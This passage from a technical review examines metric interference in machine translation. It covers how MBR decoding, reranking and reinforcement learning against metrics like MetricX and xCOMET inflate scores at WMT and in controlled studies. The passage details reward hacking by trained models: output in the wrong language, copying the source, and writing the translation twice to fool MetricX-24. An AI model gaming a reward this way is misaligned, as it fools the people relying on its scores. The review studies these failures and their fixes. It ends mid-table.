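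Their other experiment is closer to selection. A language model rewrote reference translations of 200 to 500 tokens, producing pairs that differed in length. Two professional annotators judged each pair, and the researchers kept the 1,759 pairs that both considered equal in quality. An unbiased metric would prefer the shorter version half the time. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each metric preferred the shorter version, averaged over ten languages. The last three rows are for language models prompted to mark errors.

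| Metric | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 (QE) | 56.4 | 51.9 |
| CometKiwi | 50.4 | 60.4 |
| xCOMET-XL | 52.4 | 53.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.5 | 51.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.9 | 48.9 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 40.6 | 42.2 |

With roughly 900 pairs in each direction, the standard error is about 1.7 points. Among the learned metrics, only MetricX-24 for translation from English and CometKiwi for translation into English clearly favour shorter translations. Gemini-2.5-Flash clearly favours longer ones. The bias also varies by language. CometKiwi rated the shorter version better in 76% of Japanese-to-English pairs but in only 42% of English-to-German ones.

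Selection from a large pool can amplify a mild preference. If scores and lengths follow the normal model and the candidates are equally good, the chance P that the shorter of two candidates scores higher is

$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

where ρ is the correlation between a candidate's score and its shortness. For MetricX-24 translating from English, P is 0.564 and ρ is about 0.2. The best of 128 candidates scores about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, so it would be 0.2 × 2.6, or about half a standard deviation, shorter than the average candidate. For CometKiwi into English, the difference would be about 0.8 standard deviations.

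Zhang and colleagues did not test reranking, and sampled translations of a single sentence may vary in length much less than the rewritten passages in their experiment. Real candidates also differ in quality, which weakens the influence of length on the choice. The bias would do the most harm when a candidate is shorter because it leaves something out, but they excluded those cases by keeping only pairs of equal quality.

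## What happened when optimised systems were ranked by people at WMT?

In both 2024 and 2025, the top system in WMT's automatic ranking placed lower with human raters. In 2024, Unbabel-Tower70B ranked first on automatic metrics in all 11 language pairs but averaged about third among the machine systems in the human scores. In 2025, Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first on automatic metrics in all but one language pair but finished considerably lower with human raters. Both systems were strong, but the metrics overrated them. WMT compares finished systems that differ in size, training data and decoding, so its results cannot isolate the effect of optimisation as a controlled study can.

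### How WMT turns scores into ranks

*Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) describes the ranking of 242 sets of translations. Participants submitted 105 of them, and the organisers collected the rest from online services and large language models. Raters could not evaluate them all, so the organisers used an automatic ranking, AutoRank, to choose 10 to 15 systems per language pair for human evaluation.

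AutoRank averaged two metrics, the reference-based MetricX-23-XL and the QE metric CometKiwi-DA-XL. The organisers picked metrics built on different pretrained models so that their biases would differ. For each metric, they stretched the systems' scores onto a scale from 1 for the best system to N for the worst, where N is the number of systems, and then took the average of the two:

$$\text{AutoRank}_s = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{m}\left[1 + (N-1)\,\frac{\text{best}_m - x_{m,s}}{\text{best}_m - \text{worst}_m}\right]$$

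Here x is the score of system s on metric m. Suppose there are 21 systems, with CometKiwi scores from 0.50 to 0.70 and MetricX error scores from 2 to 12. A system with 0.65 on CometKiwi and 4 on MetricX gets scaled scores of 6 and 5, which average to an AutoRank of 5.5. Unlike a simple ranking, AutoRank keeps the distances between systems.

For the human ranking, annotators used ESA in nine language pairs and MQM in the other two. The organisers averaged the ESA scores within each type of text and then across types. They also tested every pair of systems for a significant difference and gave each system a range of ranks. For example, a system ranked 5–9 among 14 entries lost significantly to four others, beat five, and did not differ significantly from the remaining four. They then grouped the systems into clusters. A system "won" a language pair if it was in the top cluster, leaving aside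 the human translation.

### Tower at WMT24

Unbabel-Tower70B is the 70-billion-parameter version of Tower-v2, from the company that develops COMET. It used MBR decoding with COMET. The table compares it with the best other machine system that people rated. Tower's AutoRank was 1.0 in every language pair. The rank ranges include human translations, but the last column excludes them. The last two rows use MQM error scores, where lower is better, and the others use ESA.

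| Language pair | Next-best AutoRank | Tower's human score | Best other machine system | Tower's rank range | Tower's place by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech–Ukrainian | 1.7 | 92.2 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 93.0 | 3–4 | 3rd of 11 |
| English–Czech | 2.1 | 91.6 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 91.2 | 2–2 | 1st of 15 |
| English–Spanish | 1.9 | 88.9 | Dubformer, 93.4 | 5–9 | 5th of 13 |
| English–Hindi | 1.2 | 90.5 | TranssionMT, 91.3 | 1–4 | 2nd of 10 |
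| English–Icelandic | 2.3 | 80.2 | Dubformer, 84.3 | 4–4 | 3rd of 10 |
| English–Japanese | 1.4 | 89.7 | Online-B, 91.1 | 7–7 | 6th of 12 |
| English–Russian | 1.9 | 88.1 | Dubformer, 89.1 | 3–5 | 3rd of 13 |
| English–Ukrainian | 1.8 | 89.8 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 90.5 | 1–2 | 2nd of 10 |
| English–Chinese | 1.7 | 89.6 | GPT-4, 89.6 | 2–4 | 2nd of 12 |
| English–German | 1.8 | 1.9 | GPT-4, 1.6 | 2–9 | tied 3rd of 17 |
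| Japanese–Chinese | 1.7 | 1.9 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1.4 | 4–8 | 4th of 14 |

Tower won eight pairs, more than any other participant's system. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose language model that the organisers had added for comparison, won nine. The three pairs Tower did not win were English to Spanish, Icelandic and Chinese. It lost Chinese very narrowly, with average scores identical to one decimal place. In Spanish and Icelandic, Tower was more than 4 points behind Dubformer, a participant's system with a clearly worse AutoRank.

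The count of eight wins is also generous, because a system can be in the top cluster even if others in the cluster beat it significantly. English to Japanese counts as a win, although Tower's range of 7–7 means that it lost significantly to six entries, five of them machine systems. The ranges rule out a significant loss to another machine system only in English to Czech, Hindi and Ukrainian.

Tower's lead on the metrics was unusually large. In the typical language pair, its AutoRank was 0.8 better than the second-place system's, which was only about 0.1 better than the third's. Human raters did not give it a comparable lead. In English to Japanese, for example, IOL-Research and Aya23 had the same human score as Tower, 89.7, but a worse AutoRank of 2.3.

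Kocmi and colleagues attribute the gap to the use of "the same metric (COMET)" in Tower's MBR decoding and in AutoRank. This explanation is plausible but somewhat imprecise. AutoRank's COMET metric is CometKiwi, a quality estimation metric, which cannot serve as the utility in MBR decoding. Tower therefore probably used a related metric to select its translations, rather than the same one.

The other half of AutoRank came from Google's MetricX-23-XL, and Tower led on that too. A system can have an AutoRank of 1.0 only if it is at or very near the top on both metrics, because after rounding, neither scaled score can be more than 0.1 worse than the best. A developer who had used MetricX-23 as an independent check on a COMET-optimised system would have found Tower in first place in all 11 pairs. Errors specific to COMET cannot explain that result. Tower may have led on MetricX partly because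 it translated well and partly because the two metrics share errors, as the controlled experiments suggest.

A system that comes first on any noisy measure tends to do worse on a second one, even if nobody optimised it for the first. Comparing Tower with the system that came second in AutoRank helps show whether Tower's drop was larger than this effect would predict. Seven language pairs had a single runner-up among the rated systems. By human score, these runners-up averaged about second place among the machine systems, while Tower averaged between third and fourth in the same pairs. The runner-up outscored Tower in five of the seven. The sample is small and the same few systems recur in it, but AutoRank seems to have ranked strong competitors fairly accurately while overrating Tower in particular.

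CUNI-GA, from Charles University, dropped much further. It had the fourth-best AutoRank (2.3) of the 15 rated English-to-Czech systems but the twelfth-best human score (82.1). Raters gave a higher score, 84.3, to the university's CUNI-DocTransformer, which had the second-worst AutoRank (4.4). "GA" probably stands for genetic algorithm, the method Jon and Bojar had used to evolve translations with high metric scores. If so, a harder search against a metric produced a larger gap between the metric and human rankings, as extremal Goodhart would predict.

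### A broader automatic ranking at WMT25

The organisers revised AutoRank for 2025. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, describe five components, each with equal weight in most language pairs:

- MetricX-24-Hybrid-XL and xCOMET-XL, used with a reference;
- CometKiwi-XL, used without one;
- GPT-4.1 and Command A, two large language models prompted to grade translations by a method called GEMBA-ESA, also without a reference.

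They also changed the scaling. Under the 2024 method, one terrible system could stretch a metric's scale until the good systems looked almost identical on it, which reduced that metric's influence on their order. The new method first converts each system's score x to

$$z_s = \frac{x_s - \text{median}}{Q_{100} - Q_{25}}$$

where Q100 is the best score on the metric and Q25 is the score that a quarter of the systems fall below. The worst quarter therefore no longer sets the unit of measurement. The organisers averaged the z values across metrics and stretched the result onto a scale from 1 to N. Because of this last step, the leading system always gets exactly 1, even if it is not the best on every metric.

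The organisers warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) that their automatic ranking "may be biased in favor of systems that employ re-ranking techniques", such as QE reranking or MBR decoding. They had included language-model judges partly to reduce this bias, but some participants had already used one of these judges, GEMBA-ESA, as a reward in training. Eleven of the 36 teams reported using MBR decoding, and nine reported using quality estimation separately.

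An inflated score can also affect which systems people rate. In 2025 the organisers selected for human evaluation the eight highest-scoring systems in the "constrained" category, which was limited to open models of up to 20 billion parameters. They then added the highest-scoring remaining systems until each language pair had about 18. A system that missed the cut kept its AutoRank as its official result. An optimised system could therefore displace a better one, and the human evaluation would not reveal the mistake because the better system was not rated.

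### Shy-hunyuan-MT

Shy-hunyuan-MT is built on a 7-billion-parameter model from Tencent's Hunyuan family. It came first in AutoRank in all but one language pair, ahead of much larger models, but human raters placed it considerably below the top systems. Its best human rank was 1–3, in English to Korean, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro won 14 pairs. As with Tower, the human results were still good for a system of its kind, and when compared only with other constrained systems, Shy-hunyuan-MT was in the winning cluster in ten pairs, more than any rival.

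The case for metric interference is weaker for Shy-hunyuan-MT than for Tower. Kocmi and colleagues list supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning among its training methods, but they don't list MBR decoding or QE reranking among its post-processing steps. If a metric inflated its scores, it probably did so indirectly, through training. In preference tuning, a system learns from pairs of translations in which one is marked as better. If the developers used xCOMET, CometKiwi or a GEMBA judge to mark the better translation, AutoRank scored the system partly on a metric used to train it. If they used people or an unrelated judge, the gap needs another explanation. The organisers' summary doesn't identify any metric used in training, so only the gap itself suggests that the system was over-optimised on AutoRank's metrics.

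At least one of the system's wins on automatic metrics did not depend on a learned metric. The organisers scored Bhojpuri and Maasai with chrF++ alone, which is not learned, because they had no evidence that the usual metrics were reliable for those languages. The system led in all but one language pair, so it must have led in at least one of these two. This suggests some real strength, although a lead in Maasai would mean little in practice, because even the best Maasai system for each type of text received average human ratings between 8.7 and 17.5 out of 100.

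Systems that relied heavily on metrics could still rank first with human raters in 2025. Algharb, a 14-billion-parameter system that used preference tuning, MBR decoding and quality estimation, took sole first place in English to Chinese. Wenyiil combined the same methods with several models and automatic post-editing, and ranked 1–3 in English to Ukrainian. Other systems that used MBR decoding did much worse, including NTTSU, whose best rank in any language pair was 14–15. These results do not show whether MBR decoding helped or hurt, because nobody entered the same systems without it.

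### Could something else explain the gaps?

The automatic and human rankings also weighted the texts differently. In 2024, social media posts made up 53% of the segments translated from English. AutoRank averaged over segments, so these posts had more than half the weight. The human score weighted the four types of text equally, which reduced the posts' share to a quarter. A system that was especially good at translating these short posts would therefore do worse in the human ranking than in the automatic one, even if the metrics made no errors.

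In 2025 the human score was a plain average over segments, but raters saw only half of the test set. The organisers chose the half on which the systems' translations differed most, since near-identical translations are little help in judging which system is better. A system that led on the full set by doing well on routine passages could lose that lead on the selected half. The selection could equally well help it, so this is no reason to expect the system ranked first by automatic metrics to fall.

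Speech is another source of mismatch between metrics and human raters. Systems received video recordings with automatic transcripts, and most of the language models worked from the transcripts, while the annotators watched the videos. A translation that reproduces a transcript error can score well on a QE metric that uses the same transcript, but badly with a rater who hears what the speaker said. Speech was the hardest type of text for the best systems in both years. However, this would explain the gaps only if transcript errors had affected Tower and Shy-hunyuan-MT more than their rivals.

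The metrics might also miss qualities that appear only across a document, such as consistent names and pronouns, because they scored one segment at a time while raters saw each passage in context. This is unlikely to explain the 2024 results, because Tower, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 all translated paragraph by paragraph. It is more plausible for 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Pro translated 95% of documents whole. The figures were 68% for Claude 4 and 36% for Qwen2.5-7B, and the organisers had to give them the remaining documents one paragraph at a time.

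Finally, metrics may be unreliable when all the leading systems are good. In 2024, English-to-Chinese translations averaged 0.2 minor and 0.1 major errors per segment, which left little for a metric to detect. For 2025, Kocmi and colleagues compared the five components of AutoRank paragraph by paragraph. For each metric, they sorted the systems' translations of a paragraph into ten equal bands from worst to best. In 56% of about 370,000 cases, the metrics placed the same translation at least four bands apart, and in 6% at least eight. Averages over a whole test set are more stable, but general unreliability should move systems up as often as down, so it does not explain why the same system led the metric rankings in many language pairs and then fell in the human rankings.

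Of these explanations, optimisation fits the 2024 results best. Tower selected its translations using a metric related to one of the ranking metrics, its lead on the metrics was out of proportion to its human scores, and controlled studies with other translation models have found the same pattern. Pombal and colleagues later used the WMT24 results to test MINTADJUST, their correction for metric interference. Optimisation could also explain the 2025 gap, but differences in document-level translation and model size are serious alternatives.

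### What changed for WMT26

For its 2026 task, WMT (2026) stopped using automatic scores to filter systems for human evaluation. It planned to have people evaluate every submitted system except broken outliers and, if there were too many entries, the worst unconstrained systems. The human evaluation would be contrastive, and no preliminary automatic results would be released. Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists the overview paper with the subtitle "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale". These changes protect the official ranking from interference and stop optimised systems from crowding others out of the human evaluation. They also remove the ready-made comparison between automatic and human rankings that exposed the gaps in 2024 and 2025, so human ranks alone cannot show whether a similar gap recurred.

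Participants have begun to use language models as judges in place of learned metrics. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) prompt a model to generate candidate translations one after another, refining its earlier attempts. Language models then compare the candidates in pairs, and the candidate with the most votes is selected. In tests on WMT25 data, this selection method worked much better than scoring each candidate separately and keeping the highest-scoring one. A gain measured with a similar judge would need the same caution as a gain on COMET.

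Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026) explain in *North Small Translate* that Cohere deliberately entered a system without MBR decoding or other search methods. They disclose that the main author also helps to organise the WMT task. Cohere did use a language-model judge as a reward in training and filtered some of the training data by GEMBA-ESA score. On WMT26 texts graded with GEMBA, the system scored 83.6, ahead of DeepL at 81.4 and Google Translate at 68.2. On another test set graded with xCOMET-XL, it scored 80.6, slightly behind DeepL at 81.8 and Google Translate at 80.8. Because the test sets differ, the reversal does not prove that training inflated the GEMBA score, but the size of the system's lead clearly depends on the grader.

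Tencent's *Hy-MT3* (2026) gives some evidence on how well metrics ranked systems in 2026. It reproduces results from WMT's separate task on automatic evaluation, averaged over eight translation directions. The system-level figure measures how closely a metric agrees with raters about which of two systems is better and how certain they are. The segment-level figure is a correlation between score differences. Higher is better for both.

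| Evaluator | Systems | Segments |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.920 | 0.735 |
| chrF | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| COMET-22 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 0.822 | 0.540 |
| CometKiwi-22 | 0.724 | 0.426 |

At the system level, chrF agreed with raters better than any of the three COMET metrics. xCOMET-XXL had been far better than chrF at comparing Chinese-to-English translations in the human evaluation by Kovacs and colleagues. Widespread optimisation could produce such a reversal. If many developers select or train systems with COMET metrics and few use chrF, the COMET metrics will overrate those systems while chrF remains unaffected.

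But the 2026 task also changed what counted as a good translation. Systems had to follow instructions about tone, terminology and file formats, and failing to do so counted as an error. CometKiwi-22 does not take those instructions as input, so it cannot detect when a system misses one. The lack of instructions would not explain why xCOMET-XXL also did worse than chrF, since both can use a reference. However, WMT had encouraged its translators to produce references by correcting machine output, which may have helped chrF by bringing the references closer to the competing systems' wording.

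## What happens when the metric is used to train the translator?

Training a model against a learned metric can improve its translations, but it can also produce text that scores well but is useless to a reader. The outcome depends largely on how far the training lets the model's output change in response to the score. Pombal and colleagues found only mild distortion when metrics only filtered the training data. At the other extreme, *Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) used MetricX-24 as the only reward in reinforcement learning, and 92% of the resulting translations were in the wrong language. When the reward also included checks on language and completeness, human raters preferred the trained model to the original.

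### From filtering to reinforcement learning

Unlike selection, training is an indirect form of metric interference, in which the metric affects the output only through the model's weights θ:

$$\hat{q} = M(x,\, h(x;\, \theta(M)),\, r)$$

A trained model translates new sentences without running the metric, so it cannot benefit from a random error that the metric makes on one particular translation, as a reranked output can. Only systematic errors, such as a preference for literal wording, carry over to new translations. But training can also lead the model to write sentences that it would almost never have produced before, whereas reranking 128 candidates only selects from the original model's output.

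There are four main ways to train with a metric, listed here from the weakest influence to the strongest:

- Data filtering: developers score existing sentence pairs with a QE metric and train the model on the best ones.
- Training on selected outputs: the model translates each sentence several times, the metric picks the best version, and developers train the model to reproduce it.
- Preference optimisation: the metric marks one translation as better and another as worse, and training makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one.
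- Reinforcement learning: the metric scores a batch of the model's translations, training makes the high-scoring ones more probable, and the updated model produces the next batch.

Filtering uses the metric only to select from existing texts, whereas in reinforcement learning the model keeps producing new text, and any wording that the metric overrates becomes more common in the next batch.

### Filtering the training data

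Pombal and colleagues trained four versions of Gemma 2B, a small general-purpose language model from Google, each on 80,000 sentence pairs. The pairs came from a pool of 10 million taken from OPUS, a public collection of translated texts. One version was trained on a random sample, and the other three on the pairs that scored highest on CometKiwi, xCOMET or MetricX, all used as QE metrics. Each filter kept about one pair in 125, which is nearly as selective as picking the best of 128 candidates. The three filtered sets had very few pairs in common.

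The table shows the four models' scores on English-to-Chinese texts from WMT 2023. xCOMET and MetricX use reference translations here, and lower MetricX scores are better.

| Training data | chrF | BLEU | BLEURT | COMET-22 | CometKiwi | xCOMET | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| random | 24.36 | 21.70 | 59.71 | 76.78 | 67.79 | 70.19 | 3.78 |
| filtered with CometKiwi | 26.57 | 26.16 | 62.73 | 79.28 | 72.99 | 74.35 | 2.86 |
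| filtered with xCOMET | 26.13 | 24.16 | 59.05 | 77.51 | 68.54 | 75.27 | 2.97 |
| filtered with MetricX | 24.04 | 23.07 | 61.87 | 78.74 | 72.08 | 74.85 | 2.66 |

CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX each give their best score to the model trained on data filtered with that metric. But by nearly every metric, training on filtered data also beats training on random data. The exceptions are small drops in BLEURT with xCOMET filtering and in chrF with MetricX filtering. In the MBR experiments, by contrast, selecting translations with a learned metric lowered the lexical metrics every time.

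The gains also transfer much better between metrics. Filtering with xCOMET raises the xCOMET score by 5.08 points. Filtering with MetricX achieves 92% of that gain, and filtering with CometKiwi achieves 82%. In a similar comparison that used Gemini's candidates and selection at decoding time, the shares were 42% and 57%. Metric family is again a poor guide to how well gains transfer. Filtering with xCOMET raises the CometKiwi score by only 14% as much as filtering with CometKiwi does, although both metrics come from the same developer. For filtering with Google's MetricX, the share is 83%.

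The agreement is probably due in part to the weak baseline. A random sample of a large public collection contains mismatched and badly translated pairs, and any reasonable metric will remove many of them. The result shows that filtering helps, but Pombal and colleagues think the interference makes it hard to tell which filter helps most. chrF, BLEU and BLEURT are the least likely to be biased by it, since none of them was used to filter data. All three rank the CometKiwi-filtered model first, but their rankings differ on second place. No human raters judged these models.

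### Learning from selected or preferred translations

Liu and colleagues used LLaMAX3-8B, a language model that covers more than 100 languages, to produce 32 translations of each sentence. They kept the one with the highest reward, which combined MetricX-24 with checks on language and completeness, and fine-tuned the model on the selected translations as if these were human references. For comparison, they trained another copy by reinforcement learning with the same reward.

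The table gives averages over up to 1,414 language directions. spBLEU is BLEU calculated on word pieces, so it works for languages without spaces between words. xCOMET and MetricX use reference translations and give any output in the wrong language the worst possible score.

| Model | spBLEU | xCOMET-XL | MetricX-24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| original LLaMAX3-8B | 17.27 | 64.97 | 7.42 |
| trained on selected outputs | 18.82 | 67.27 | 6.70 |
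| trained by reinforcement learning | 19.49 | 71.34 | 5.40 |

Training on selected outputs achieved 70% of reinforcement learning's gain in spBLEU, a lexical metric, but only 36% of its gain in the learned metrics xCOMET and MetricX. Reinforcement learning's larger advantage on the learned metrics could be partly over-optimisation, or it could reflect real improvements that spBLEU is poor at detecting.

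Preference optimisation makes use of the bad candidates as well as the good ones. In its best-known form, direct preference optimisation, developers take a better translation y⁺ and a worse one y⁻ and train the model to reduce the loss

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

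Here π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy of the original model, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls when π makes y⁺ more probable, and y⁻ less probable, than π_ref does.

The metric only decides which translation is y⁺, so the loss treats a tiny difference in score the same as a large one. In the earlier normal example, the optimised metric had a correlation of 0.71 with true quality, so it would reverse the labels on a quarter of random pairs. Developers can reduce that share by using only pairs with a large difference in score. Over thousands of pairs, random mistakes largely cancel out, but a consistent bias in the metric does not.

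Human raters at WMT25 evaluated systems trained this way, with mixed results. They ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT far lower than its metric scores did, but placed Algharb alone in first for English to Chinese. Both systems also used other methods, so their ranks do not isolate the effect of preference optimisation.

### How the reward changes the model

Most recent work on reinforcement learning for translation uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each source sentence, the model samples a group of translations, usually eight or 16. The metric gives each one a reward r, and the training algorithm converts the rewards into advantages:

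$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

It then makes translations with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable, limiting the size of each change. The cycle repeats with a new group sampled from the updated model.

Suppose four translations have MetricX error scores of 2, 4, 4 and 6. Their rewards are −2, −4, −4 and −6, and their advantages are about +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If the error scores were 2.0, 2.1, 2.1 and 2.2, the advantages would be the same. A spread of 0.2 points, or a fifth of a minor error, therefore changes the model as much as a spread of 4 points. When all the translations in a group are good, much of the remaining difference in their scores may be metric error, and the formula magnifies it.

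Developers can add a penalty that grows with the KL divergence between the trained model and the original. This keeps the model's output closer to the kind of text the metric was developed on. Liu and colleagues gave the penalty a small weight of 0.01, and some other studies leave it out.

### High scores for useless translations

Translation researchers knew about the danger before large language models became dominant in the field. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023), Yan and colleagues trained models to optimise automatic metrics. They used minimum risk training, an older method that adjusts a model to reduce the expected penalty over a sample of its translations. According to Pombal and colleagues' summary of the result, models optimised for BLEURT can produce absurd translations that receive high BLEURT scores.

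Liu and colleagues found similar failures with newer metrics. To improve translation for languages with few human translations, they trained on 254,000 untranslated sentences and used MetricX-24 without references. In this setup, the metric receives the source and the translation but not the name of the target language. When MetricX-24 was the only reward for LLaMAX3-8B, the share of output in the wrong language rose from 7.67% to 92.43%. The spBLEU score for translation from seven test languages fell from 15.73 to 1.47.

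One of their examples is an English sentence about the founder of the company Ring, who could not hear his doorbell from his garage. The model was supposed to translate it into Chinese. MetricX-24 gave these error scores to three failed attempts:

- a Chinese version with invented details about attracting customers: 3.70;
- a translation into Japanese: 3.59;
- an English paraphrase of the source: 0.66.

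The untranslated sentence scored best. xCOMET can also give high scores to translations in the wrong language. It gave 97.90 out of 100 to a Korean translation of another sentence that should have been translated into Chinese.

Another failure came from the design of MetricX-24, which receives the source, the translation and any reference joined together. A very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, learned to write its translation twice, and the metric apparently treated the second copy as a perfectly matching reference. The small model did this in every case after training on MetricX-24 alone, but the larger models never did.

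Selection can expose some of the same faults, as when selection with CometKiwi-22 returned Chinese text for an Icelandic translation. But selection can return a bad output only if the original model produces it. With LLaMAX3-8B, an error that affected one output in 13 before training became the normal result afterwards.

Huang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *TAPO*, found that the same reward can help one model and ruin another. They trained two small models to translate mathematics problems into English before solving them. The training rewarded correct answers and scored the translations with xCOMET, CometKiwi or chrF++. In judging the translation step, the translation metric had a weight of only 25%, and the correctness of the answer had the other 75%. They used no KL penalty.

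Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was not part of the reward, then rated the English translations from 0 to 100. These are its ratings for the model based on Qwen2.5-3B, with the average taken over ten source languages:

| Reward | German | Spanish | French | Swahili | Bengali | Thai | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (original model) | 84.07 | 87.30 | 85.89 | 7.72 | 58.60 | 77.68 | 67.42 |
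| correct answers only | 82.69 | 86.76 | 85.89 | 19.94 | 62.59 | 79.09 | 70.12 |
| answers and CometKiwi | 85.82 | 89.02 | 87.21 | 30.03 | 67.06 | 80.96 | 73.87 |
| answers and xCOMET | 51.49 | 51.52 | 54.85 | 0.00 | 70.88 | 82.71 | 61.04 |
| answers and chrF++ | 87.47 | 89.83 | 87.11 | 29.29 | 68.89 | 82.70 | 74.64 |

The model trained with the xCOMET reward learned to copy the source text instead of translating it, because xCOMET often gives such copies a high score. For Bengali and Thai, however, xCOMET worked at least as well as the other rewards. Ratings collapsed in Swahili, German, Spanish and French, the only four of the ten languages that use the Latin alphabet. Of these, only Swahili was in the training data, so the model may have learned to copy on Swahili, which it could hardly translate, and then done the same with the other three.

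The other model, based on Llama3.2-3B, did not start copying. Its average rating rose from 66.00 to 77.76 with the xCOMET reward, slightly more than with CometKiwi. It was trained on both German and Swahili, so the alphabet alone cannot explain the difference. But its Swahili was much better from the start, at 50.17 against 7.72 for Qwen, so copying may have offered little advantage over real translation.

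Qwen solved 45.3% of the Swahili mathematics problems after training with the xCOMET reward, compared with 40.9% after training on correct answers alone, even though its Swahili translations were rated at zero. Checking only the answers would miss this fault, because a system can improve at its main task while its translation step stops working.

CometKiwi held up better than xCOMET here and needs no references, but it failed on Icelandic, so it is not a safe reward in general.

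### Repairing the reward

To fix the faults in MetricX-24, Liu and colleagues added two checks. A language-identification program called GlotLID tests whether the output is in the right language, and a word-alignment program measures how completely the translation covers the source. The full reward, which they call WALAR, is

$$r = \begin{cases} -25 & \text{if the language is wrong} \\ -\text{MetricX error} + 20 \cdot F_1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

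The alignment program pairs words in the source and the translation that have similar meanings. If the source has m words, the translation n words, and the program finds a pairs, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2a}{m+n}$$

For example, if a ten-word source and its ten-word translation have nine word pairs, the F1 is 0.90. Adding four invented words to the translation lowers it to 18/24 = 0.75. With a weight of 20, the reward falls by 3 points, the same as for three minor errors on MetricX. Leaving words out also lowers F1, because fewer source words are paired. Words copied from the source would match perfectly, so a second program first removes passages in the wrong language.

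The weight of 20 came from a comparison on separate validation texts. A weight of zero leaves only MetricX-24 and the language check.

| Weight of word alignment | spBLEU | xCOMET-XL | MetricX-24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.88 | 73.58 | 4.38 |
| 5 | 18.32 | 73.99 | 4.82 |
| 10 | 19.21 | 73.44 | 5.17 |
| 15 | 19.55 | 72.85 | 5.15 |
| 20 | 19.71 | 72.53 | 5.27 |
| 25 | 16.66 | 71.09 | 5.35 |

MetricX-24, the optimised metric, gives its best score when the alignment check has a weight of 0, meaning that it isn't used. More surprisingly, xCOMET scores are nearly the same at weights of 0 and 5, although spBLEU scores differ by more than 5 points. On the test texts, the model trained without the check averaged about 13.0 spBLEU, well below the original model's 17.27. Liu and colleagues chose the weight by spBLEU because they suspected that training had inflated the learned metrics.

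They blame the low spBLEU on added content. The model trained without the alignment check produced translations averaging 79 tokens, compared with 65 for the model trained with the full reward and 62 for the references. But the original model's translations were even longer, at 83 tokens, so length cannot fully explain why the model without the check scored lower than the original.

Another approach is to update the scorer as the translator changes. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *RIVAL*, on English translations of informal Chinese video subtitles. Their scorer was a reward model trained to prefer GPT-4o's translations to those of Qwen2.5-7B, the model they wanted to improve. Unlike COMET and MetricX, it was not trained on human ratings. It distinguished the two models' translations with 99.5% accuracy.

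Despite that accuracy, the reward model worked poorly as a reward. During reinforcement learning, Qwen's reward kept rising, but Qwen began to add content that was not in the source. When GPT-4o judged Qwen's translations against its own, the gap first narrowed and then widened again. Gao and colleagues found the same rise and fall in general language models. Li and colleagues attribute it to the reward model's training data, which contained only translations that Qwen had produced before reinforcement learning began. They also used no KL penalty to keep later translations similar to those.

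Their remedy is to alternate reinforcement learning with retraining the reward model. After each round, they collect new translations from the updated Qwen and retrain the reward model to tell these apart from the stronger translations. They keep some older examples so that the reward model can still detect earlier mistakes. On a scale from 1 to 4, GPT-4o's accuracy rating for the subtitles was 2.69 after the first round, 3.28 after the second and 3.06 after the third. Ordinary fine-tuning on GPT-4o's translations gave 2.97. The CometKiwi score rose from 65.22 to 66.27 to 66.49 over the three rounds, even though GPT-4o's rating fell in the last one.

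In a second experiment, on WMT texts, they also trained the reward model to predict BLEU. These are the results for English to Chinese:

| Training | BLEU, preference only | CometKiwi, preference only | BLEU, with BLEU signal | CometKiwi, with BLEU signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| round 1 | 33.34 | 69.64 | 34.76 | 69.12 |
| round 2 | 31.74 | 70.83 | 38.62 | 69.72 |
| round 3 | 30.14 | 71.91 | 39.39 | 72.60 |

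When BLEU was not part of the reward, it fell as CometKiwi rose, the same pattern seen with MBR decoding. After BLEU was added to the reward, both scores rose, and the final CometKiwi score was slightly higher than without it. Improving CometKiwi therefore did not require a loss of BLEU. However, the higher BLEU score is not independent evidence of quality, because the translator was trained to raise it.

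Training also affected languages it did not include, which selection cannot do. After three rounds of training with BLEU as the signal, English-to-German BLEU fell from 27.23 to 25.25 and CometKiwi from 71.53 to 68.74. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered them further, to 22.16 and 67.88.

To test whether GPT-4o was a reliable judge of subtitle translations, Li and colleagues had three people rate them too, and report that the ratings agreed closely. But GPT-4o also wrote the translations that Qwen was trained to approach. It could therefore rate Qwen's translations higher for resembling its own style, much as a metric gives higher scores to translations it was used to select.

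### Do the gains extend beyond the reward?

A useful test compares a small trained model with a much stronger system. *PEGRL* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to translate a sentence and then edit its own draft, using the sum of CometKiwi and chrF++ as the reward. The table compares the trained model with DeepSeek-V3.2, a far larger model, on English-to-Turkish texts from WMT 2024.

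| Model | CometKiwi | xCOMET | chrF++ |
|---|---|---|---|
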